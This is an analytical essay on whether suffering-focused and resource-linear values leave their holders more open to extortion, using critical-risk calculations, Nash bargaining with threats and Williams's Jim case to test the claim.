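# Are suffering-focused and resource-linear values especially vulnerable to extortion?

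## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Extortion is demanding something from someone by threatening to make them worse off, by their own values, than if the threatener had done nothing. Familiar threats are to money, property or bodily safety, but threatening something a person cares about morally can work just as well. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether groups with different values could share the long-term future by bargaining, gives an example. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

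The case suggests more generally that people who care intensely about preventing suffering, or who see value as growing in proportion to the resources they control, may give threateners more leverage than people who care mainly about themselves or who think there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can get. If so, these values have a disadvantage that their advocates should consider.

Published support for the claim is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill say in the Forethought essay that they "have not particularly dug into this issue", although they think it is important. They also say that very little has been written publicly about threats, partly because researchers hesitate to circulate work that could make threats more likely by teaching people about them. A footnote in the collected edition of the essays, MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), lists only two earlier texts. The claim is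 therefore closer to a plausible worry than a worked-out result, and some of the relevant thinking may exist only in private.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say more about a related question, how much value executed threats would destroy. In a footnote to MacAskill's edition, they suppose that 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, even the worst such threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, because those resources no longer produce good (one point) and do harm instead (another point). If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the harm from that 1% outweighs the good from the other 99%. This arithmetic covers only the damage done once a target has refused. It leaves out how readily a target gives in and how often threateners single that target out. A value system could do badly on one of these three counts and well on another.

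### Extortion, trade and retaliation

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the mechanics of threats, points out that once a threat has been made, extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining: both sides do better if the target concedes something than if the threatener carries out the threat. The two differ in how the outcomes compare with the default option, meaning what would have happened otherwise. In a trade, both parties change what they do and both end up better off than the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless she receives something, and carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too, or at least gains her nothing. Retaliation also harms both sides, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other party.

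The post *extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the order of moves. The threatener leaves the default alone or makes a threat. The target then surrenders or resists, and if the target resists, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. Surrender has to be the threatener's best outcome, or the threat would have no point. Surrender also has to leave the target worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat has to leave the threatener worse off than dropping it or never having made it.

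All of this depends on knowing the default, which is where the disagreement starts. The Forethought essay gives buying a caged bird to release it as an example of trade for moral reasons. If the seller catches birds for the pet market anyway, the purchase is trade. If he catches extra birds because he knows some customers will pay to free them, it starts to look like extortion, and the customer may be unable to tell which it is.

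*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers defining the default as whatever an agent would do if she simply pursued her own interests. Under this definition, laws that punish bystanders for failing to help in an emergency count as extortion, because a pure egoist would walk past and the threat of punishment leaves him worse off than his default. Yet most people gain from such laws and regard them as legitimate, and one could equally call the arrangement a trade. The essay concludes that people condemn extortion and tolerate retaliation for largely practical reasons: the average person loses from extortion, whereas the possibility of retaliation can keep people cooperating.

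The law has not settled the matter either. Berman's *Blackmail* (2010) starts from the general principle that a conditional threat is permissible when the threatened act is permissible. Blackmail fits this principle badly, since revealing an embarrassing truth is often lawful but demanding money for silence is often a crime. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in MacAskill's edition that legal systems recognise duress and forbid many threats, especially of violence, but do not rule out value-destroying threats in general. They think this suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. They also doubt that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable.

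The definition in the opening sentence uses inaction as the baseline. Alice's threat clearly fits, assuming she would otherwise have left the animals alone. The definition excludes threats merely to withhold a benefit. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider these less worrying, because a threatener can usually exert more leverage for the same personal sacrifice by threatening a specific harm.

### When a target yields

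Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the American research institute RAND, set out a simple model of the problem in a March 1959 lecture, later printed as Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing normally hurts the threatener too, so her threat is inherently implausible. She can make it more plausible by binding herself irrevocably, by putting up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down, by making the victim unsure what would be rational, or by seeming (or being) irrational. The victim has to judge how likely punishment is, given any such steps.

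Four quantities describe the target's choice. The target has resources W and values having them at V(W). The threatener demands a concession, x. The threatened loss, D, is how much worse the outcome would be, by the target's own values, if the threat were carried out. The execution probability, q, is the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener carries out the threat if the target refuses.

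A target who concedes ends up with V(W − x). A target who refuses keeps V(W) but faces a chance q of losing D, so refusal has an expected value of V(W) − qD. Conceding is at least as good as refusing when V(W − x) ≥ V(W) − qD, or, rearranged:

V(W) − V(W − x) ≤ qD

The left side is what the concession costs, and the right side is the expected harm from refusing. Dividing both sides by D gives the execution probability at which the two options are equally good:

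critical risk = [V(W) − V(W − x)] / D

The target prefers to refuse below the critical risk and to give in above it, so a low critical risk makes the target easy to extort. If the fraction is greater than 1, the concession is worse for the target than the threatened harm, and the target prefers to refuse however credible the threat is.

The term comes from the same period of Ellsberg's work. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), based on another of his 1959 lectures, the Soviet government must choose between launching a nuclear attack and waiting, which risks an American one. Its critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which it would be indifferent between the two. This equals the loss from attacking divided by the loss from being attacked, both relative to no war, and so has the same form as the fraction above.

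The rule relies on the strong assumptions that the target maximises expected value, that payment reliably ends the matter, and that nobody else is watching. The last assumption often fails. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that paying $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000 if it invites further threats. A target who foresees this should include the extra loss when calculating the loss from conceding.

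In an example from the same essay, a target owns $10,000 and values every dollar equally. The threatener can press a button that destroys all of it, at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to. The critical risk is the $1,000 concession divided by the $10,000 threatened loss, or 10%. If the target thinks there is a 5% chance she will press the button, refusing costs him $500 in expectation, so he should refuse. At 20%, refusing costs $2,000 in expectation, so he should pay. The target is therefore open to extortion even though he cares only about his own money.

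In the next case, the target has Bob's values and a threat to mistreat animals replaces the button. Suppose Bob would otherwise spend the money on art and education, which he values at one unit per dollar, and that the mistreatment would count as a loss of 10,000 units if suffering weighed the same as other things. His critical risk is again 10%. In draft work, MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. A weight of 4 raises the threatened loss to 40,000 units and lowers the critical risk to 2.5%, and a weight of 10 lowers it to 1%, so this case supports the claim so far.

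But suppose Bob would have spent the $1,000 on relieving suffering, and that each dollar spent this way achieves one unit of relief before weighting. The weight then multiplies the value of what he gives up as well as the threatened loss, so the critical risk returns to 10% whatever the weight is. Bob's vulnerability to extortion therefore depends on how bad the threatened harm is compared with the good the money would otherwise have done, and caring intensely about suffering does not by itself make him easier to extort.

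### Four features that the claim combines

People usually imagine that Bob gives suffering heavy weight, values goods in direct proportion to resources, thinks there is no limit to how bad things can get, and cares about harm wherever it occurs. These traits affect different parts of the rule, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

Heavy weight on suffering works through the threatened loss, with the qualification just given.

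Linear values affect extortion by changing how much a target loses when it concedes. On resource-linear values, twice the resources are worth twice as much, without limit, so a rich target loses as much value by giving up $1,000 as a poor one does. For a target with diminishing returns, the same payment matters less as wealth grows. Working out which kind of values leads to larger payments overall requires a bargaining model. Linear values don't have to be altruistic. The Forethought essay mentions people who might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. The essay is pessimistic about linear views, largely because two groups that each want all resources for their own very particular use have little to gain from trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that linear views would still do badly from compromise and trade if everyone could prevent value-destroying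 threats, so their pessimism is weak evidence that linear values make a target more vulnerable to extortion.

A floor on how bad things can get caps the loss that can be threatened, so the critical risk for a given concession cannot fall below the loss from conceding divided by that cap. Without a floor, a threatener who can keep adding victims can in principle make up for any lack of credibility by threatening something larger, although she is still limited by her abilities and by what she would have to give up. A view can have a ceiling on how good things can get without having a floor. The Forethought essay says that if such a view tallies goods and bads separately, the bads would probably outweigh the goods if executed threats used up a small but meaningful share of resources.

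Agent-neutral concern means caring about a harm regardless of who causes or suffers it. If Bob cares about animals in this way, Alice can threaten to harm any animal and does not need to reach Bob, his family or his property. If he believed only that he must not mistreat animals himself, he could regard Alice's cruelty as her wrong and give it little weight in his own decision. The concern need not be about suffering either, since a person who cares in the same way about rainforests or old paintings is vulnerable to a threat to burn them.

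The comparison with self-regarding values, which concern only what happens to the agent and what it owns, also leaves out many values in between. The parent of a kidnapped child may face an enormous threatened loss without holding any unusual moral theory. Showing that suffering-focused or linear values are *especially* vulnerable would require comparing targets who differ in only one feature and face threats that require the same resources from the threatener.

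### Varieties of suffering-focused view

Suffering-focused views differ in how much weight they give to suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, who defend suffering-focused ethics, describe a diverse family of views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering, and they say that membership is a matter of degree. On moderate views, which they call "weak negative", happiness and other goods count, but reducing suffering generally counts for more. At the other end, strong negative utilitarianism holds that one should minimise suffering and that nothing else matters. A threshold view lets goods outweigh ordinary discomforts but treats suffering beyond a certain severity differently. It may also include lexical priority, which ranks one aim so far above another that no amount of the second outweighs any amount of the first. Knutsson and Vinding themselves hold that preventing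 severe suffering is always more important than creating anything good for its own sake, and they doubt that such goods exist.

The effect of Alice's demand depends on which of these views Bob holds. If he is moderate, the threatened loss is finite and the fraction applies as it stands. If he is purely negative, he values his money only for the suffering it can prevent, so his concession and the threatened harm are both measured in suffering, and any extra weight on suffering cancels out. If he has lexical priorities and would give up only lesser goods, the critical risk is zero, so even very improbable threats are a problem for him.

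Many suffering-focused views are also pluralistic. Knutsson and Vinding mention some that combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights and other duties, some that stress personal qualities such as incorruptibility, and some that give suffering priority in politics but leave more room for other aims in private life. They also cite Ohlsson's 1979 principle, which forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if this means that someone else dies, suffers unbearably or is degraded. It is not obvious whether Bob would break that principle by keeping his money when Alice, not he, does the harm. If Bob recognises a duty not to reward extortion, he might refuse to pay even when the yield rule, applied to suffering alone, favours paying.

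## What bargaining models say about the shape of a value function

In the yield rule, V is the value the target puts on his resources and D is the threatened loss. "Resource-linear" describes only V, so we learn little from it about how much he would concede, as three numerical cases show. In each, the target owns W = 100 units and faces a threatener who makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and we calculate the largest concession he would make.

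### A gamble with the target's own resources

Suppose the threatener can destroy 99 of the target's 100 units, and the target thinks there is a 10% chance that she will do so if he refuses. If his values are linear, say V(w) = w/100, he cares only about the average number of units he keeps. Refusing leaves him with 90.1 on average, so he will hand over up to 9.9.

A target with logarithmic utility, V(w) = ln w, gains the same value each time his resources double. Each extra unit therefore matters less to him than the one before, and losing nearly everything is especially bad. If he refuses, his expected value is 0.9 ln 100 + 0.1 ln 1 = 0.9 ln 100, the same as owning about 63.1 units for certain (the gamble's certainty equivalent). He will therefore pay up to about 36.9 units, almost four times as much as the linear target. If the threatener asks for 20 units, the linear target gives in only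 if he thinks the probability of execution is above about 20%, while the logarithmic target gives in above about 5%.

Other shapes follow the same pattern. A satiable target with V(w) = w/(1 + w), whose value approaches but never reaches 1, will hand over up to 84 units. A target with increasing returns, whose value grows with the square of his resources, will hand over only about 5. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes an agent with increasing returns, who thinks the value of a happy brain is proportional to the square of its size. She would rather have a 50% chance of all available matter than a guarantee of half of it, because half the matter yields only a quarter of the value. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. He expects most factions to have diminishing returns, since they can satisfy their most important concerns first, and this gives them a reason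 to compromise instead of fighting for everything. Diminishing returns also make them give up more to escape an uncertain threat to what they own.

Curvature matters here because refusing risks a very large loss. If the threatener can destroy only 10 of the target's 100 units, and there is a 10% chance she will, a linear target pays up to 1 unit and a logarithmic target up to 1.05. If she is certain to destroy 99 units, both pay up to 99, since any smaller payment leaves them with more than the 1 unit they would otherwise keep. So when a threat is against the target's own resources, linear values make him no easier to extort than diminishing returns do, and often harder.

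### A certain harm to someone else

Now suppose the target is sure that the threatener will harm a third party if he refuses, and that he counts the harm as a loss of D = 0.1 regardless of what he owns. The linear target values each unit at 0.01, so he will hand over up to 10 units. The satiable target will hand over up to about 92, because his 100 units give him a value of 0.99 and about 8 units would still give him 0.89.

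Greater wealth widens the gap. With 1,000 units, the linear target still pays at most 10, while the satiable target pays up to 991. A ceiling on how good things can get therefore does not protect someone who also cares about harm to others. A satiable target who cared only about himself would pay nothing, because the harm would not matter to him.

The contrast between 10 and 92 relies on an assumption about scale. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on when extortion pays, points out that a person's utility function is defined only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all their utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of their choices. So a loss of 0.1 for one person is not inherently equal to a loss of 0.1 for another. The comparison above treats the harm as equally bad for both targets because each values owning 100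 units at about 1, which makes the harm about a tenth as important as everything they have.

One could just as well match the two targets on how much they value their last unit, by multiplying the satiable target's V by about 102 and leaving the harm at 0.1. The satiable target then gives up at most 9.1 units, slightly less than the linear target, which reverses the order.

A more practical test is to ask both people what they would give up to prevent the same harm if a flood were the cause. If both answer 10 units, both will also pay up to 10 to a threatener who is certain to carry out the threat if refused. The difference in the shape of their values affects the payment only when the threat is uncertain, and then only slightly. If there is a 10% chance that the threat will be carried out, the linear target pays up to 1 unit and the satiable target up to 1.1. Linearity therefore does not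 determine how much a target will pay. Whether satiable people are generally easier to extort remains open, because that depends on how much each person would give up to prevent the harm.

### Harm that grows with the number of victims

In the last case, the threatener chooses how many people or animals to harm. Each victim adds 0.1 to the threatened loss, so D = 0.1n for n victims. This harm may keep growing because a threatener may be able to create new victims, whereas property damage stops when there is no property left to destroy. The table gives the largest payment, in units, when the target is sure the threatener will act. "Floor" here means the target counts no amount of harm as worse than a loss of 0.1.

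| Target's values | 1 victim | 5 victims | 10 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear goods, no floor | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Linear goods, floor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Satiable goods, no floor | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Satiable goods, floor | 92 | 92 | 92 |

The targets in the first two rows value resources identically, so the missing floor explains why one surrenders everything at ten victims while the other never gives up more than 10 units. The satiable target without a floor also surrenders everything by the tenth victim. But a floor helps only if it is shallow compared with the value of what the target owns. The satiable target's floor saves him just 8 units, and a linear target who capped the harm at 1 instead of 0.1 would still surrender everything.

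A linear V even gives a wealthy target some protection. If he owns 1,000 units, each still worth 0.01 to him, the threatener needs 100 victims to take everything. A satiable target's holdings are never worth more than 1 to him, so ten victims are enough however rich he is. Larger threats can also succeed with less credibility. Against the linear target with 100 units and no floor, a threat to harm 100 victims can extract everything even if there is only a 10% chance that it will be carried out.

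### Nash's model of bargaining with threats

These figures are upper limits on what a target would give up. A threatener who would lose something by carrying out the threat might settle for less. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. It covers two parties whose interests are neither completely opposed nor identical, and who can make an enforceable agreement.

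Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise the model in two stages. Each side first chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine what each side gets without an agreement, its disagreement payoff. The sides then agree on the feasible outcome that maximises the product of their gains over these payoffs:

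(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs. Since both sides know how the second stage works, each chooses its threat to improve its share of the agreement.

The solution becomes simple when utility is transferable, meaning that one side can hand value to the other unit for unit, as with money that both value linearly. The product is then largest when both sides gain equally from agreeing. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with the resulting formula. Each side receives half the total available, plus half the difference between its own disagreement payoff and the other side's:

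u₁ = ½(total) + ½(d₁ − d₂)

u₂ = ½(total) + ½(d₂ − d₁)

Suppose two sides have 100 units each, and one can spend 10 units to make the other lose 50. The target has no threat of its own. If the talks fail, the threatener is left with 90 units and the target with 50, for a total of 140. If they reach a deal, nobody carries out a threat and the total stays at 200. Splitting the 60-unit gain equally leaves each side 30 units better off than if the talks had failed, so the threatener gets 120 and the target gets 80.

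A target who was certain the threat was real would have paid up to 50 units, so Nash's solution gives the threatener less than half of what she could get with a take-it-or-leave-it demand. In general, if carrying out the threat would make her lose c units and him lose h, the solution transfers (h − c)/2 units from him to her, which is zero when their losses are equal.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to any number of players. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, and her power to refuse makes her position worth 25% of total output. If refusing without a valid reason carries an expected punishment equal to some fraction of the lost output, the value of her position falls quickly. When that fraction is one half, her position is worth about 6% of output, a quarter of its original value.

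The formula also applies to ordinary trade. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the example of two hot-dog sellers who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers if they go to the same place. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn $680 between them if the first had the beach to himself and the second went to the airport. The formula divides this into $440 and $240, so both are better off than by default. In the 120/80 example, someone who would have kept 100 units if left alone loses 20 under the same formula. Extortion differs from trade in how the outcome compares with the default, but the formula has no term for the default, so its prediction that a target will pay does not make the payment legitimate.

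Kalai and Kalai show that the main theories of bargaining and arbitration with threats all give this 120/80 split when side payments are possible, so it does not depend on using Nash's theory. But they require that the players can make binding agreements with side payments and are risk-neutral, which means caring only about average payoffs. People with resource-linear values fit the risk-neutrality condition well, but people with sacred values are poorly suited to side payments because, as Tomasik notes, an offer of money can make them less willing to compromise.

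### What the model implies for different values

To apply the formula to moral threats, one can measure a harm by the number of units the target would give up to prevent it. Suppose the loss of 50 in the 120/80 example is harm to animals, which the target considers as bad as losing 50 units. If he comes to care twice as much about the animals but values his resources the same, h rises to 100 and his payment rises from 20 to 45. If he would have spent the resources on relieving similar suffering, however, their value to him also doubles, so the payment stays at 20.

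The floor matters as much in Nash's model as under the yield rule. Suppose each victim costs the threatener 2 units, and a linear target regards each victim as equivalent to losing 10. The target then pays 4 units per victim, and a threat against 25 victims takes everything he owns. If his value function instead has a floor at the loss from one victim, he pays 4 units, and the threatener gains nothing by threatening a second victim.

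The shape of V also matters, though the same warning about scales applies. When utility is not transferable, we have to maximise the product directly. Suppose the threatener values resources linearly and can cause the outside harm of D = 0.1 at a cost of 5 units. A linear target with V(w) = w/100 pays her 2.5 units, while a satiable target with V(w) = w/(1 + w) pays about 70.

All these results assume that the threatener will carry out her threat if the talks fail, even though she would then be better off not doing so. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce show how reputation could replace this assumption. In their model, two players keep interacting while they bargain, and there is a small chance that either is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy. An ordinary player can imitate a type who always demands her share under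 Nash's solution and carries out the corresponding threat until the other side concedes. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, this strategy guarantees her almost all of that share. Abreu and Pearce argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated game than in Nash's original one.

Both versions still rely on enforceable contracts, which a kidnapper and a family do not have. In Nash's two-stage model, the parties also always reach an agreement, so no threat is ever carried out. The model can help estimate how much a target pays, but not how much harm executed threats would cause.

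### When risk aversion hurts and when it helps

A person is risk-averse if they prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. In these models, risk aversion and diminishing returns are the same thing, since both mean that the value function V flattens as resources grow. A target with linear values is risk-neutral about resources.

*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates two theorems that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published in 1981. If one bargainer is more risk-averse than another over the whole range of outcomes, any given opponent does better against the more risk-averse one. This holds for Nash's solution and for the alternative that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. The theorems apply when the bargainers are dividing something whose value is certain and failing to agree is the worst outcome. In the 120/80 example, a target with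 logarithmic instead of linear utility pays a risk-neutral threatener about 23 units instead of 20.

Rausser and Simon argue that bargaining theorists have read too much into this result. In their view, a bargainer's strength depends on how he feels about risks that include a breakdown of the talks or a comparably bad deal. They show that someone can be more risk-averse than another person about every gamble except those involving such outcomes, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. A target's bargaining position therefore depends little on how quickly his values level off when things are going well, and much more on how steeply they fall near the outcome he would face if he refused.

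Risk aversion can even help a target if giving in is risky. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) studied agreements that might leave one player worse off than no agreement. The more risk-averse that player is, the better the terms must be before he accepts.

Extortion often involves agreements like this, because the threatener may take the money and do the harm anyway. Suppose refusal is certain to leave the target with 50 of his 100 units. If he pays, he still has a 20% chance of losing 50 units on top of his payment. A linear target will pay up to 40 units for this deal, and a logarithmic target only about 34. The logarithmic target pays less because paying is the gamble here. He paid more than the linear target in the earlier case, where refusing carried a 10% chance of losing 99 units.

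The economist Martin J. Osborne found another exception in a model where the bargainers are uncertain about each other and each waits for the other to give way. When one player becomes more risk-averse, the opponent may do worse, contrary to Nash's result for riskless outcomes. A player may even want to seem more risk-averse than he is. How exploitable values are therefore depends on what is uncertain and what each side knows, as well as on the values' curvature.

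### Three ratios for judging a threat

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* takes a rougher approach. It uses the earlier example of the $500 button and the $1,000 demand. Here Alice threatens Bob, and each owns $10,000. The essay proposes three ratios:

- r₁ is what the threatener gains if the target gives in, divided by what she loses by carrying out the threat. Here it is 1,000/500 = 2.
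- r₂ is what the target loses by giving in, divided by the further loss he avoids. Here it is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- t, the threat ratio, is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener. Here it is 10,000/500 = 20.

The essay suggests that extortion works well only if r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. Alice's threat meets all three conditions. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, r₁ would drop to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would rise to 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay. If the button destroyed all of her own money as well as his, t would be only 1.

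Two of these ratios can be converted into probability thresholds. The target's critical risk equals r₂/(1 + r₂), which gives the same 10% for Bob as the yield rule, so requiring r₂ to be below 1 means requiring a critical risk below 50%. If Alice is committed to pressing the button whenever Bob refuses, she expects to gain from the threat only if the chance that he yields is greater than 1/(1 + r₁), or one in three in this example. The thresholds of 1 are therefore rules of thumb for people who think the odds are about even. A demand with r₂ = 2 can still succeed against a target who is 90% sure that the threatener will act.

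If the parties bargain as Nash described and both value money linearly, the threat ratio alone determines whether a threat passes all three tests. The payment set by Nash's formula is always less than half the threatened harm, so r₂ is below 1. At that payment, r₁ equals (t − 1)/2, so it exceeds 1 whenever t exceeds 3. In Bob's case, the formula predicts that he will pay $4,750, far more than the $1,000 Alice demands.

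The essay also uses the ratios to look for defences. Making extortion a crime lowers r₁, and so does holding wealth in a form the threatener cannot take. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, Alice could threaten to annul it and erase his memory of it, but he would have nothing she wanted. Hiding one's values makes the most effective threat harder to find. When people share many values, a threat is more likely to hurt the threatener too, which lowers t.

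One weakness of the threat ratio is that it depends on how the two parties' utilities are scaled relative to each other. This doesn't show in the button example because Alice and Bob both value money linearly, so dollars provide a common scale. Without a common scale, multiplying Bob's utilities by ten would raise t from 20 to 200 while leaving r₁, r₂ and all his choices unchanged. A claim that suffering-focused people face higher threat ratios is therefore incomplete without a way to compare their utilities with the threatener's. One way is to express each side's losses in terms of the resources they would give up to avoid them.

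The essay lists several questions that the ratios leave open. One is why Alice would spend $500 to press the button once Bob has refused, which is the credibility problem Ellsberg identified. Another is the size of the threat, which the examples take as given. A larger threat lowers r₂ but costs more to carry out, which lowers r₁. According to the essay, this trade-off should stop threateners from always choosing the largest threat available. But in Nash's model with a linear target who has no floor, until one side runs out of resources, adding a victim to the threat raises the payment if it costs the threatener less than the target would give up to spare that victim.

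The ratios also cover only one threatener and one target. With more than one threatener, the result can depend heavily on how their powers combine. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, two regulators' positions are together worth 42% of total output if both must approve before anyone can produce anything. If approval from either is enough, their positions are together worth only 8.5%, because each can undercut the other's threat.

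## Threats to create victims compared with threats to property

A threatener can destroy no more property than the target owns. If the target values resources linearly, he will never give up a larger share of his holdings than the probability he assigns to her carrying out the threat if he refuses. She can therefore get everything only if he is certain she would carry it out.

Threats to create victims do not tie payment to credibility in this way. If the target's values have no floor, the threatener can make up for low credibility by threatening to create more victims. If the linear target owns 100 units, counts each victim as a loss of 10 units, and considers her only 1% likely to act, she needs to threaten 1,000 victims to take everything he owns.

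Her resources still limit her. If harming each victim takes 2 units, harming 1,000 would take 2,000, and the target may well doubt that anyone would use so much because he refused to hand over 100. The probability that she carries out the threat therefore tends to fall as the threat grows, but it may not fall fast enough to cancel the larger harm.

The limit on property threats is a limit on the resources a target can lose. It also limits the loss of value only if losing everything is finitely bad. Logarithmic values fall without limit as holdings approach zero, so a target with such values would give up almost everything to avoid even a small chance of losing it all. In practice, most people who lost all their property would still have their ability to work or the help of others.

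Once a threatener has carried out a threat to destroy the target's property, she has nothing left to threaten. After harming a group of animals, however, she can return with the same demand, because the target cares as much as before about the next group.

### Guarding, hiding and owning little

Someone who fears for his money can lock it up, insure it or move it out of reach. These measures can't protect a stranger or an animal, because the threatener chooses whom to harm and where. If Alice can't reach the animals on Bob's land, she can buy others elsewhere. Bob would have to protect every animal she might use or restrain Alice, and individuals can rarely do either without help from a state or many allies.

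Owning little does not protect the victims either, but it makes the threat less profitable. Suppose the mistreatment would cost Alice $500 and Bob owns only $100. Even if he gave her everything, she would gain only a fifth of what carrying out the threat would cost her, so she has little reason to make it. Poverty helps less if she wants something other than money. A poor target can still work, vote, keep a secret or do something he considers wrong, and a threatener may value any of these more than his savings.

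Someone who cares only about himself can't be extorted by threats against others, however many victims the threatener adds, but he can still be extorted by threats against his own body and property. If Bob values his own safety and possessions as much as this target does, his concern for animals gives Alice a second way to extort him.

Competition between threateners widens this difference. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same person and try to outbid each other with larger threats. Threats to his property can't exceed what he owns, but threats to create victims can keep growing. The target cannot satisfy everyone, so some threateners may carry out their threats. The essay tentatively concludes that such auctions would not work very well, because giving in to many threats means giving up more, which makes refusing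 more attractive.

### Causing harm, destroying goods and withholding them

Instead of threatening cruelty, Alice could threaten to destroy something Bob values, stop doing things he values, or decline to produce something he values even though producing it would take little sacrifice. Moorhouse and MacAskill list these options in a footnote to the collected edition by MacAskill, and think they usually give her less leverage, for the same personal sacrifice, than threatening a specific harm.

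Suppose that, by Bob's values, Alice can do r times as much damage with a given sum by causing harm as by destroying or withholding goods. If the demand is the same and Bob considers both threats equally likely to be carried out, the yield rule implies that his critical risk is r times lower when she threatens harm. In their footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill in effect claim that r is usually greater than 1, but they neither estimate it nor give a model from which to derive it.

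Their view has some structural support. Alice can destroy only goods that already exist and withhold only what she would otherwise have provided, but neither limit applies to creating new harm. But the claim is about leverage per unit of resources spent, and it could fail for a particular target, such as someone devoted to a single irreplaceable building that Alice could burn down with one match.

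The footnote also sets aside "legal and other considerations", which is a large exception. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people today usually have far fewer legal remedies against someone who threatens to withhold a large amount of good. A threatener who fears prosecution might therefore prefer that threat, even though it is weaker.

### Whether suffering-focus makes the difference

Alice's threat can work even if Bob does not hold a suffering-focused view. A classical utilitarian, who wants to maximise total happiness minus suffering and weighs the two equally, also thinks that mistreating animals makes the world worse. So do many people with no moral theory. The table shows what a threatener could exploit in each kind of concern, taken by itself.

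| Target's concern | Whom she can threaten to harm | Which goods she can threaten to destroy | Can she create new victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himself and his property | Only him | Only his | No |
| His children | His children | Those his children need | No |
| A shrine or a forest | Nobody | The shrine or the forest | No |
| Classical utilitarianism | Any being that can suffer | Anything that produces happiness | Yes |
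| Strong negative utilitarianism | Any being that can suffer | Only those whose loss causes suffering | Yes |

A parent may give up everything for one child, but parents have a limited number of children and can partly protect them. A stranger cannot gain leverage by creating more of them. The parent's concern is also not fully agent-neutral, because he cares whose child is in danger. A person devoted to a shrine is in a similar position, because the shrine can be burned down only once.

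The threat is open-ended because the target objects to something a threatener can keep producing, and each new instance adds to the loss. This is true of suffering, but also of other things. If a believer considers every mocking copy of a sacred image a further desecration, wherever it appears, a threatener with a printing press could add to the believer's loss indefinitely without hurting anyone.

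A suffering-focused view gives each victim more weight, which lowers the critical risk unless the target would otherwise have spent his resources relieving similar suffering. It also changes which threats are worth making. A classical utilitarian would give up resources to stop someone from blocking the creation of a happy community, even if blocking it caused no suffering, but a strong negative utilitarian, who thinks only suffering matters, would not. A threatener therefore has fewer options against him, but those that remain are the harms that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to give her the most leverage.

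### Jim and the captives

All of this assumes that the target counts harm done by someone else as a reason not to refuse. Bernard Williams attacked that assumption with a story in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, arrives in a small town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty inhabitants, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one captive himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

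According to Williams, utilitarianism implies that Jim should shoot, and that this is obviously right. He traces this answer to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, on which people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do. He argues that the doctrine follows from any theory on which only states of affairs ultimately have value, because on such a theory it doesn't matter whether an outcome comes about through another person's choice. A utilitarian's decisions therefore depend to an indefinite extent on other people's projects. Jim's duty, for example, depends on what Pedro intends to do. Williams thinks this attacks people's integrity, because it requires them to set aside the commitments they have built their lives around whenever someone else's plans change the calculation.

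The case is not quite extortion, because the soldiers would have shot the captives anyway, so the captain's offer improves on the default, and he wants nothing in particular from Jim. It would be extortion if the captain heard that Jim was carrying a valuable collection of plants and seized twenty people because he expected Jim to hand it over to save them. Once they had been seized, a utilitarian who ignores the effect on future threats would compare the same kinds of outcome as before. The captain would have changed what Jim ought to do simply by arranging for something worse to happen if Jim refuses.

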